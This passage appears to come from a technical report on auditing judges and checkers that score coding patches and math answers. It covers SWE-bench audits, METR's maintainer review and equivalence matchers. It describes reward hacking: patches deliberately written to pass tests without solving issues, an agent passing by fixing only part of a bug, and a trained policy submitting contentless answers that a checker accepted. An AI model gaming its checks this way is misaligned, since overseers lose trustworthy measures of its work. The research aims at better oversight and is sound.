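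Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, also use wrong variants of the reference, and report that 77% of Verified tasks let at least one through. They show how a gap of this kind catches a real agent. An issue in Django, a web framework, changes how its `escape` function writes special characters. A second function, `urlize`, turns those characters back before it makes links, so the fix has to change both. One agent changed only `escape`, and passed because the tests check only `escape`. Li and colleagues keep a new test only if the reference passes it, a wrong variant fails it, and harmless rewrites of the code don't affect it. Their tests reduced the top ten agents' scores by 4.2% to 9.0%. (They also cite Wang and colleagues' 29.6%, the 260 patches out of 877, as the share that is incorrect. It is the share that behaves differently.)

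### The 28.5% figure

Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that a patch known to be wrong passes the tests on 28.5% of sampled Verified tasks. The figure comes from the first version of Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and part of the reference patch for 49 tasks, and asked it for patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. It apparently succeeded on 14.

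In November 2026 Rajan lowered the rate to 22.4%, or 11 tasks, because the only patches that passed on the other three were the real fix, even though the attacker had been asked for wrong ones. This happened more often when Rajan used a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and hid the reference from it. In that test, 31% of the passing patches matched the reference. An audit that counts such patches as wrong because the attacker was asked for wrong ones will overstate the checker's errors.

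The rate also depends heavily on what the attacker can see. Sonnet 5.5 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 57.8% of the tasks when it could see part of the reference, and on 32.0% when it could not. A stricter definition, which requires the difference to appear on an input that the issue mentions, also lowers the rate. Sonnet 4 met this definition on only 4 of the 49 tasks (8.2%).

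Rajan also looked at patches that nobody had designed to cheat. A published set of agent records, used to train an open coding model, contains only attempts that passed their tests. Of 873 patches from this set whose text differed from the reference, 169 gave a different answer on a case described in the issue. No person labelled these cases, but a model reviewer judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. Estimates based on two reviewers ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%.

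### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | Verified tasks with insufficient tests | 26 of 500 (5.2%) |
| UTBoost | wrong patches among those that passed these 26 tasks | 92 of 584 (15.7%) |
| Wang and colleagues | passing patches that fail the project's other tests | 68 of 877 (7.8%) |
| SWE-ABS | Verified tasks on which new tests reject a passing patch | 251 of 500 (50.2%) |
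| SWE-ABS | passing patches that new tests reject | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) |
| Li and colleagues | Verified tasks on which a wrong variant passes | 77% |
| Rajan | tasks on which Sonnet 4's wrong patch passes | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
| Rajan | wrong fixes among patches selected for training | 60 of 873 (6.9%) |

Some of these rates count tasks and others count patches. Task rates tend to be higher because a task is counted if its tests accept a single wrong patch, even if 25 other agents solved it correctly. UTBoost's 15.7%, unusually, covers only tasks that the team already knew to be badly tested.

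How thoroughly one searches for incorrect patches matters at least as much. SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's tests on its own collection of 11,041 passing patches, and they rejected 105, or about 1%. SWE-ABS's own tests rejected 2,184 of the same patches. Some of the gap may come from tests that are too strict, but most of it presumably comes from a more thorough search. A low rejection rate may therefore mean either that the benchmark's original tests are good or that the search for incorrect patches was not thorough.

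The highest rates of accepted incorrect code come from people or models that deliberately write wrong code, so they show what the tests would permit. Agents trying to solve the task exploit only some of these weaknesses. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan found attacks that passed the tests on 9 of 112 tasks, but confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones from leading models. The measured rate also depends on the audit method. Rajan notes that a separate audit, TestJack, which used other models and a looser standard of proof, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE.

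Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, compared 33 studies but declined to calculate an overall rate because the studies use different sets of patches and define errors differently. They also warn against treating every departure from the reference as a mistake, since the reference may include behaviour that the issue never required. In MBPP, another set of short Python problems, only about half of the solutions that stricter tests newly rejected proved wrong on inspection.

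The rates for patches are more useful for an audit, because the policy's reward comes from the judge and the policy has no direct incentive to attack the tests. The rates for deliberate attacks matter if whatever raises the judge's score also happens to get incorrect code past the tests, or if the policy learned to special-case tests in earlier training.

*a* is the share of wrong work that passes, which none of the rates in the table measures. The patch rates give the share of passing work that is wrong, so calculating *a* from them also requires the number of patches that failed. The 30 agents in the SWE-ABS study made 15,000 attempts, of which 11,041 passed and 3,959 failed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches that had passed. If those rejections were right and all the failed patches were wrong, the original tests passed 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, so *a* is about 36%. The same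 calculation for Wang and colleagues' three agents, using their estimate of 11%, gives about 13.5%.

A benchmark's tests can miss a large share of wrong patches even when fairly few of the patches that pass are wrong. This is more likely with strong agents. They submit fewer patches that fail the tests, so wrong patches that pass make up a larger share of their mistakes.

### Correct code and code that maintainers want

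More tests would make the checker more accurate about whether code works, but software maintainers also require more than working code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests written by AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

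METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for their strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches merged would score 50%. Merge rates were about 35 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores before this adjustment and about 24 points lower after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

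A maintainer can refuse a working patch because it is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions, and no test should fail it for that. The refusals therefore do not mean that half of the patches were broken. Maintainers could also say that a patch left the issue unsolved or broke other code, and some refusals did concern such bugs. But code quality was a common complaint, especially about GPT-5. METR notes that the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after the first review. It also says that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems.

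A team auditing a judge of code therefore has to decide what the judge should detect. If the policy should learn to write code that works, tests are the right kind of reference, although an incomplete one, and maintainers' refusals over style should not count against a judge that accepts the patch. If the policy should learn to write code that maintainers would merge, adding tests will not supply the right labels, because the checker would still mark a judge wrong for correctly rejecting an unreadable but working patch. Maintainers' decisions would be closer to the target, but they are also noisy, as the 15 or so rejected human patches show.

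The judge's rubric has to match this choice. A judge told to reject messy code will disagree with a test suite even when neither makes a mistake, and the audit will count the disagreement as an error.

### A judge that finds the bug

Suppose the team chooses working code as its criterion and uses SWE-bench Verified for its audit tasks. Under the assumptions that gave an *a* of 36%, about 59% of the 30 agents' patches are correct. The checker is wrong on 14.6% of attempts, so a perfect judge would have a measured accuracy of 85.4%.

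On these patches, the judge from the earlier example would again have a true accuracy of 93.0%. If its errors were independent of the tests' errors, its measured accuracy would be only 81.3%. It would appear to reject 22% of correct patches instead of 5%, mostly because the tests had accepted wrong patches that the judge correctly rejected.

The PolyFit patch deletes missing *x* and *y* values separately, so the two lists can become misaligned. A judge that reads the code carefully will catch this and reject the patch, but because the patch passes the tests, the audit records a false reject. A judge that only checks whether the patch deals with missing values will accept it and be marked correct. Adding a single test in which only *x* is missing would reverse both marks.

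## OpenAI's two audits and the tests that reject correct code

Tests that developers wrote for one fix can also reject a different fix that works. Adding more tests doesn't solve this, since each new test may require something else that the issue never mentioned. In the audit's arithmetic, these false rejections determine *b*, the share of correct work that the checker rejects.

False rejects are harder to demonstrate than false accepts. As Aggarwal and Hu point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), one wrong patch that passes shows that a test suite is weak, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. To find out, somebody has to compare it with an informally worded issue. The best-known attempts to do this at scale come from OpenAI, which endorsed and then abandoned two versions of SWE-bench within two years.

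### Two endorsements and two withdrawals

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove unfair tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test passes only code that issues a warning in the exact words they chose while discussing the fix. The agent receives the user's complaint but not that discussion.

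The developers who screened the original benchmark flagged tests as unfair in 61.1% of the 1,699 tasks they examined. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI excluded the task if any of them gave it a severe rating.

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't specify. In 26 (18.8%), they tested features that the issue hadn't requested. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.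 OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which can help them guess details that the issue leaves out.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Pro's tasks come with written requirements as well as a problem description, which should leave less to guess. But in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation without naming a replacement.

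### A working fix with the wrong name

One of the faulty Verified tasks comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. If the code contains `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

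Suppose an agent writes a function called `read_type_hint` that looks up these notes, and has pyreverse call it when drawing each class. The diagram comes out as the user wanted. But the developers' own fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. The agent's version has no function with that name, so Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file, and the patch fails even though it draws the diagram correctly. To pass, the agent would have had to guess the function's name and the file where the tests expect to find it.

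None of the three people who screened this task in 2024 can have given its tests a severe rating, because one such rating would have excluded the task from Verified. Anyone who has the developers' fix at hand can easily overlook the fault, because that fix contains `get_annotation`.

A task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests for features that its description doesn't mention. The developers resolved three issues in one pull request, but the task description contains only the last one. OpenAI reports that models often fix that issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

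In other cases, a single value decides whether the code passes. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django task in which a date-entry form crashes if a user submits an enormous year. The issue doesn't specify what the form should return instead. One reasonable fix returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0".

### What the 59.4% refers to

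The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that gave o3 trouble. The engineers found 82 of these faulty, which is 16.4% of the 500 tasks in Verified, and they didn't audit the other 362. Some later papers treat the 59.4% as a figure for the whole benchmark. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *SWE-Cycle* that nearly 60% of Verified's tests are flawed.

OpenAI says in its summary that the tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks reject correct submissions, but in its breakdown it assigns only 75 tasks (54.3%) to the two categories that clearly describe such tests.

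The share of all Verified tasks with unfair tests is probably above 16.4%, because o3 will have satisfied some over-strict tests by making the same choices as the developers. Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks by giving two language models each task's description and tests and asking whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both answers were no. On 206 tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this procedure flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of those with fair tests. On Verified, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

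These error rates come from clear cases, so they may be higher on borderline tasks. The models also couldn't see the project's code, where an existing convention might settle a detail that the issue leaves open.

### How OpenAI audited Pro

The audit of Pro began with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first, agents built on Codex, its coding agent, investigated each task inside its repository, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby code clarified what the instructions left open. After several such investigations, a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of Pro, were judged broken.

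In the second review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI sorts the defects into four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of implementation that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer.
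- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a contradictory task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions will fail.

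The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label on 9.4% of Pro's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

Other audits of Pro have also found many unfair tests, though their figures measure different things. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 258 tasks (35%) as having over-strict tests, but the researchers couldn't measure the false-alarm rate on Pro because they had no set of Pro tasks known to be fair. In the audit described in *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a language model scored each task's tests and people reviewed the results. The audit kept 461 of the 731 tasks, but its score penalised weak checks as well as over-strict ones, so the 270 rejected tasks don't all have unfair tests.

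The most thorough review came from Scale AI, which maintains Pro, and the AI company Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%, with the help of 23 engineers who worked for 404 hours. The 66% includes defects other than unfair tests. In 247 cases the main defect lay in the grading program or its environment, and many of those repairs only stopped the checker from running irrelevant tests. The tests demanded something unstated in 141 tasks and contradicted the instructions in another 15, which together make up 21% of Pro.

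Dan and colleagues usually repaired such a task by adding the missing requirement to its instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, had to solve it from the new text alone. If that engineer's code failed the hidden tests, the team did not release the repair. Every agent configuration that the team tried had failed on the old versions of 18 of the tasks with repaired instructions. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. The new text makes the tasks easier by supplying a detail that the agents had no fair way of knowing.

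### What an audit of failures leaves out

OpenAI chose its 138 Verified tasks by looking at where o3 failed, which is an efficient way to find over-strict tests because they cause failures. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved.

The same choice underrepresents weak tests. If a task's tests accept almost any plausible patch, o3 will pass in nearly every run, and the task will never enter the sample. OpenAI's breakdown of the 138 tasks has no category for weak tests, although SWE-ABS found gaps in the tests for about half of Verified's tasks. The studies of false accepts have the reverse limitation, because they started with patches that had passed and so could not find correct ones that had failed.

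The Pro audit was less one-sided because its filter covered every task, but it also relied on traces of models' failures. This may be why it found so few low-coverage tests, since an incomplete patch that passes looks like any other success and leaves no failure to investigate. The drop in Pro scores under SWE-ABS's stricter tests suggests that weak tests affect more than 4.1% of Pro's tasks.

To estimate both kinds of error, an auditor has to sample tasks at random and examine the passes as well as the failures. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, did this for Pro. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model decide whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. The evidence is weaker than the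 design because the sample was small, a language model judged which patches were correct, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result.

### A judge that accepts a valid fix

A judge that receives the pylint issue and the patch with `read_type_hint` should accept the patch. But the patch failed the tests, so the audit records a false accept, and the judge looks too lenient.

This happens most on the hardest tasks. On the 117 Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, the top 30 agents had submitted 2,434 failing patches. When they had a language model loosen the requirements that the issues left open, 1,331 of these patches passed. If all 1,331 are correct and the other 1,103 are wrong, the judge from the earlier examples, which accepts 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work, would accept about 1,375 of the 2,434. Its false-accept rate in the audit would be 56%, compared with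 10% on tasks with fair tests.

The 1,331 is an upper limit, because loosening a test can also let wrong patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failing patches they regraded passed. Most of those that passed came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected had missed a related case. But even if only half of the 1,331 were correct, the judge would appear to accept a third of all wrong work on the flagged tasks.

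Real judges look more lenient on hard tasks, though over-strict tests seem to explain only part of this. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three judges with Verified's tests on patches from 35 agents. For the median agent, two of the judges each accepted about 66% of the patches that failed the tests, and the third accepted 40%. Li estimates that the judges accepted failed patches 38 to 48 percentage points more often on issues that no other agent had solved than on issues that all the other agents had solved.

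Li then gave GPT-5.5 a sample of 175 failed patches that at least two judges had accepted, along with the issue, the developers' fix and the tests for each, but not the test results. GPT-5.5 considered 41 of the patches correct, and for 18 of them noted that the tests might demand more than the issue did. Allowing for such errors lowered the judges' average false-accept rates by only 2 to 4 points. This suggests that most of the leniency was real, although seeing the developers' fix may have made GPT-5.5 too ready to agree with the tests.

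Some of Li's agents were weak and made many real mistakes. As a policy improves in training, real mistakes should become rarer, while over-strict tests continue to fail its correct patches. If the policy solved every task, every failed patch would be correct, and a perfect judge would have a measured false-accept rate of 100%. The measured rate can therefore rise during training even if the judge doesn't change. Li found no sign that GPT-5.5 disputed more failures from the stronger agents, but the sample contained at most five such failures per agent, too few to show a modest trend.

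False accepts and false rejects partly cancel in a benchmark score, but they add up when the tests are used to audit a judge. Suppose that 30 agents' 15,000 attempts contain both the 2,184 wrong patches that SWE-ABS found among the passes and Aggarwal and Hu's 1,331 correct patches among the failures. Both counts are probably too high. The average score would be 5.7 points too high, but the tests would be wrong on 23.4% of attempts, so a perfect judge would have a measured accuracy of 76.6%. The judge from the earlier examples would have a true accuracy of 93.4% and, if its errors were independent of the tests', a measured accuracy of 73.8%.

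A team that saw those figures might well make the rubric stricter. On the pylint task, a stricter rubric would improve agreement only if it led the judge to reject a patch that produces the right diagram.

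## Mathematics answer checkers that reject equivalent answers

A mathematics problem often has a single correct answer, but there may be many ways to write it, and the answer key usually contains only one. If the policy uses another, the matcher may reject a correct solution, much as the pylint tests rejected a working fix because of a function's name.

### Where a correct answer gets lost

Extraction is the first step that can fail, because a setting that suits the way one model writes its answers may not suit another model. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points. Extra words in the answer key can also prevent a match. In an example from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), the key opens with "The generating function is", while the response contains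 only the function. The algebra library SymPy failed to match the two, partly because of those words.

Normalisation should then remove differences in punctuation and layout, but the equality test has to recognise some mathematical equivalences. The pairs below come from three studies of correct answers that matchers reject: *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026).

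| Reference | Response | What the matcher has to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2. | a full stop after the answer |
| 18.8° | 18.8 | a missing unit |
| 1/3 | 12/36 | a fraction not in lowest terms |
| (−∞, −5) | *k* < −5 | an interval written as an inequality |
| (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) | solutions in a different order |
| π/4 | 45° | radians and degrees |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | conversion between units |

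Sometimes the matcher would need to see the question to judge an answer correctly. If a problem asks for a fraction in its simplest form, 12/36 is wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *CompassVerifier* that language models and algebra tools tend to accept equivalent expressions even when the task was to simplify. It is also unclear how much rounding to allow. Xu and colleagues count 1.3% as correct where the key has 1.27%, but some examiners would not.

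### How often rule-based checkers reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers, which compare answers using hand-written rules. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to decide whether each response matched the answer key. On a sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o's decisions closely matched those of two human annotators.

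For answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 0.99. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, so they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers (*b* in the audit's notation). On general-science questions, which include physics and finance, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58, so they rejected 42% to 65%.

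Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models solve complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. If so, *b* will rise as a policy improves.

As with the coding tests, the share of accepted answers that are wrong understates the false-accept rate *a* when most answers are correct. If 80% of answers are correct and recall is 0.93, a precision of 0.99 means that 1% of accepted answers are wrong, but the false-accept rate is about 3.8%.

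False accepts may also be more common when the answers are complicated. Aggarwal and colleagues compared Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker from Hugging Face, with OpenAI's o3 model, which also received the reference answer, on matrices, sets, inequalities and piecewise functions. They sampled 200 answers on which the two disagreed, half accepted only by Math-Verify and half only by o3. Two people labelled each answer, and o3 was right on 94% of the 168 that both people labelled the same way.

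The human annotators labelled 93 of those 168 answers as not equivalent to the reference, and o3 misjudged only 10 of the 168. Math-Verify must therefore have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. The team chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, so these counts don't measure how often such errors occur, but they do show that rule-based checkers can accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones.

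### Asking a language model about the rejections

Most errors by rule-based checkers are false rejects, so one remedy is to have a language model review only the answers that the rules reject. In this report, that model counts as a checker rather than a judge, because it is given the reference answer and only has to decide whether the rejected answer matches it.

Huang and colleagues added a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to Math-Verify in this way. On DeepScaleR, one of the four datasets, recall rose from 0.935 to 0.968 and precision fell from 0.995 to 0.986. This means that for every 1,000 correct answers in the data, the model recovered about 33 and accepted about 9 more wrong ones. On the harder Skywork-OR1 dataset, the same calculation gives about 26 correct answers recovered and 33 more wrong ones accepted, so the model added more errors than it removed.

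The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with different checkers as the reward. They also tried a fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model, which had higher precision and recall than the original when reviewing rejected answers.

| Training data | Rules only | Rules plus another small model | Rules plus the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
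| General science | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The first two rows give average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, and the third gives scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The "other small model" was the original DeepSeek model in the first row and a published checker called general-verifier in the other two. Both improved on the rules alone, with the largest gain in general science, where the rules reject the most correct answers.

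The fine-tuned model looked better before training but produced worse policies. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the reward it gave rose sharply, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not. The policy had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the fine-tuned model accepted. In the science run, the policy finished slightly below the 36.4 it scored before training.

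A checker that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did not have this problem. When Huang and colleagues used one as the second stage, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o reference throughout training. The original DeepSeek model also had no trouble in its run, but in a separate test it accepted many of the same empty answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find them.

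### What the 38.5% measures

Xu and colleagues studied false rejects on a larger scale. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and kept the 226,000 answers that were in the required format but were rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker. Two language models then compared these answers with the answer key, and both marked 87,000 (38.5%) as correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and agreed with the models on all but one.

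In their abstract they write that over 38% of the model's responses suffer from false negatives. But 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, and the audit needs *b*, the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. To calculate it, assume that there were exactly a million responses, that all of them had the required format, and that every accepted response was correct:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
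|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 774,000 | 0 | 774,000 |
| Rejected | 87,000 | 139,000 | 226,000 |
| Total | 861,000 | 139,000 | 1,000,000 |

Then *b* is 87,000 out of 861,000, or 10.1%. If a tenth of the responses lacked the required format, only 674,000 would be accepted and *b* would be 11.4%. Both figures are within the 7% to 14% range that Huang and colleagues found. They may be slightly low, because Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both reviewing models agreed.

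The share of rejected answers that are correct also depends on how good the policy is, as with the failed patches. With *b* fixed at 10.1% and no false accepts, that share is 9% if the policy solves half of the problems and 66% if it solves 95% of them.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, also called *TinyV*, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to recognise false rejects. Like Huang's hybrid, it reviews only the answers that the rules reject, and it adds about 6% to the training time. With TinyV, the trained policy's average score rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one 7-billion-parameter starting model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another.

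For the first of these models, nearly all of the gain came from one of the four benchmarks, which Xu and colleagues had built from 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. The score on that benchmark rose by 10 points, while the average over the other three rose by 0.2 points. For the second model, the average over those three rose by 1.6 points.

### The objection to model-based checkers

A second-stage model can correct the rules' false rejects, but it never reviews the answers that the rules accept, so it can't remove their false accepts and can add more. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues do not report how many false accepts TinyV adds.

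The harm from adding a language-model checker depends on the model. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker on 500 MATH problems falsely rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model checker falsely rejected 16.2% and falsely accepted 33.6%. If 60% of the audit answers were correct, a perfect judge would have a measured accuracy of 93.8% against the rule-based checker and 76.8% against the language-model checker. If the model reviewed only the answers that the rule-based checker rejected, and the two checkers' errors were independent, the false-rejection rate *b* would fall to 1.7%. But the false-acceptance rate *a* would rise from zero to 33.6%, and the perfect judge would score 85.5%, lower than with the rule-based checker alone.

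Stronger models do better, as o3 did in the disagreements with Math-Verify, but models still often misjudge difficult comparisons. Liu, Liu and colleagues built a test from cases where several models had disagreed about whether an answer matched the key. On the mathematics part, GPT-4o was right 63.9% of the time and GPT-4.1 66.6%. The team's own 32-billion-parameter checker, trained for this task, reached 84.1%. Models can also be inconsistent. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, sometimes judged answer A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A equivalent to C.

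The kind of collapse that Huang and colleagues saw is less likely in an audit, where the reward comes from the judge. But a policy that has learned to fool the judge might also fool a similar model in the second stage. That model's false accepts would stay out of the labels if its acceptances were used only to select answers for a qualified person to grade afresh.

### Rewriting the answer key

The studies so far all relied on people or language models to decide which rejected answers were correct. Xin avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning 1/3 into 12/36. If a checker compares the rewritten answer with the original and rejects it, that is certainly a false reject. Xin also used rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding one to a number, to find false accepts.

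Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Two are settings of Math-Verify. The default setting reads LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third is a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then SymPy.

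| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

Each configuration's score covers only the kinds of rewrite that Xin considers it designed to handle, so Xin's description of this as a spread of 41 points on identical inputs is not quite right. For example, the string normaliser rejected every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set, but none of these rejections lowered its score. The spread also depends on the 2,000 synthetic answers that Xin added to the reference set. Without them, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moves narrowly into first place.

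Math-Verify's LaTeX and plain settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs of equivalent answers. The LaTeX setting accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3, while the plain setting and the string normaliser rejected all of them and the cascade returned no verdict on any.

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the false rejects in the LaTeX setting. A full stop or a line break after a fraction was enough to cause a rejection, which should be easy to fix. Xin concludes that simple clean-up matters more than the difficult task of parsing mathematical notation, which earlier accounts had considered the source of most failures.

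But the 93.0% also reflects the choice of rewrites, about half of which changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these and a similar share of the rewritten sets (37.5%), but the sets contributed few failures because there were only 634 of them. A policy that answers many questions about sets and never ends an answer with a full stop would produce a very different breakdown. Xin acknowledges that real answers don't contain the rewrites in equal proportions.

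### Rejection and no verdict

The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer. Each time it failed, the program could not read the answer and returned nothing. Training and evaluation software often records this as a fail, but an audit should record it separately from a rejection. If a missing verdict is counted as a rejection, a judge that accepts a correct answer that is a set appears to have made a false accept. A checker that always crashed would also appear to reject every wrong answer.

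Excluding the answers on which the checker returns no verdict avoids both mistakes but changes the sample. With the cascade, the audit would lose all its unreduced fractions and rewritten sets, so it could not measure how the judge handles them. Xin recommends reporting the share of answers on which a checker returns a verdict alongside its accuracy on those answers.

### When 10,001 equals 10,000

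The cascade's numerical comparison allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. An answer *x* passes against a reference *r* if

|*x* − *r*| ≤ 0.0001 × |*r*|.

The checker accepts any answer within 0.01% of the reference answer. It rejects 10,000 when the reference is 9,999, because the permitted difference is 0.9999, but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, because the permitted difference is then exactly 1. When the reference is a million, it accepts any answer within 100.

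When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, the cascade accepted all 206 altered answers whose reference was 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 whose reference was smaller. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% therefore depends on the share of large numbers in the sample. The other three configurations rejected every altered answer.

Such a tolerance is sensible for a measured length, but not for a count, such as the number of possible arrangements. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, and an audit that uses this checker would penalise a judge for catching them.

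### When the key is wrong or incomplete

A better matcher cannot help if the reference answer is faulty. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined a dataset that earlier researchers had built from a model's supposedly incorrect answers. In a first sample of 20, 8 were correct. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and compared the "incorrect" answers with these lists.

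Zhu and Kang excluded 16.4% of the dataset as correct answers that had been wrongly rejected. In 9.0% of the dataset, the problem had several valid answers and the key listed only some of them. Most of the remaining exclusions came from poor equivalence checking. Like the 38.5%, these percentages are shares of rejected answers, not values of *b*. They may also be somewhat high, because Zhu and Kang accepted the risk that GPT-5 Pro would list some invalid answers as valid in order to make sure that only wrong answers remained.

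Some teams check answer keys by having a model solve the problems. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a training project whose data contained incorrect and inconsistent keys. GPT-OSS-120B solved each problem once, and a second model compared the result with the key. This confirmed the keys for about 80% of the items. The first model then made four more attempts at each remaining problem, and the team accepted the key if any attempt matched it, which confirmed another 8%.

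An unconfirmed key may be wrong, or the problem may have been too hard for the model, so discarding all such items would leave an audit with easier problems than the policy faces in training. A confirmed key can also be wrong, because one matching attempt in five is enough to keep a key with a mistake that the model also tends to make. A judge based on a similar model may then accept the same wrong answer.

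Liu, Liu and colleagues use a separate label, "invalid", for items with ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys and for responses that break off or repeat themselves. An audit could also label faulty items invalid and exclude them from the judge's score, since neither accepting nor rejecting a response to such an item shows whether the judge can recognise correct work.

### One judge, four configurations

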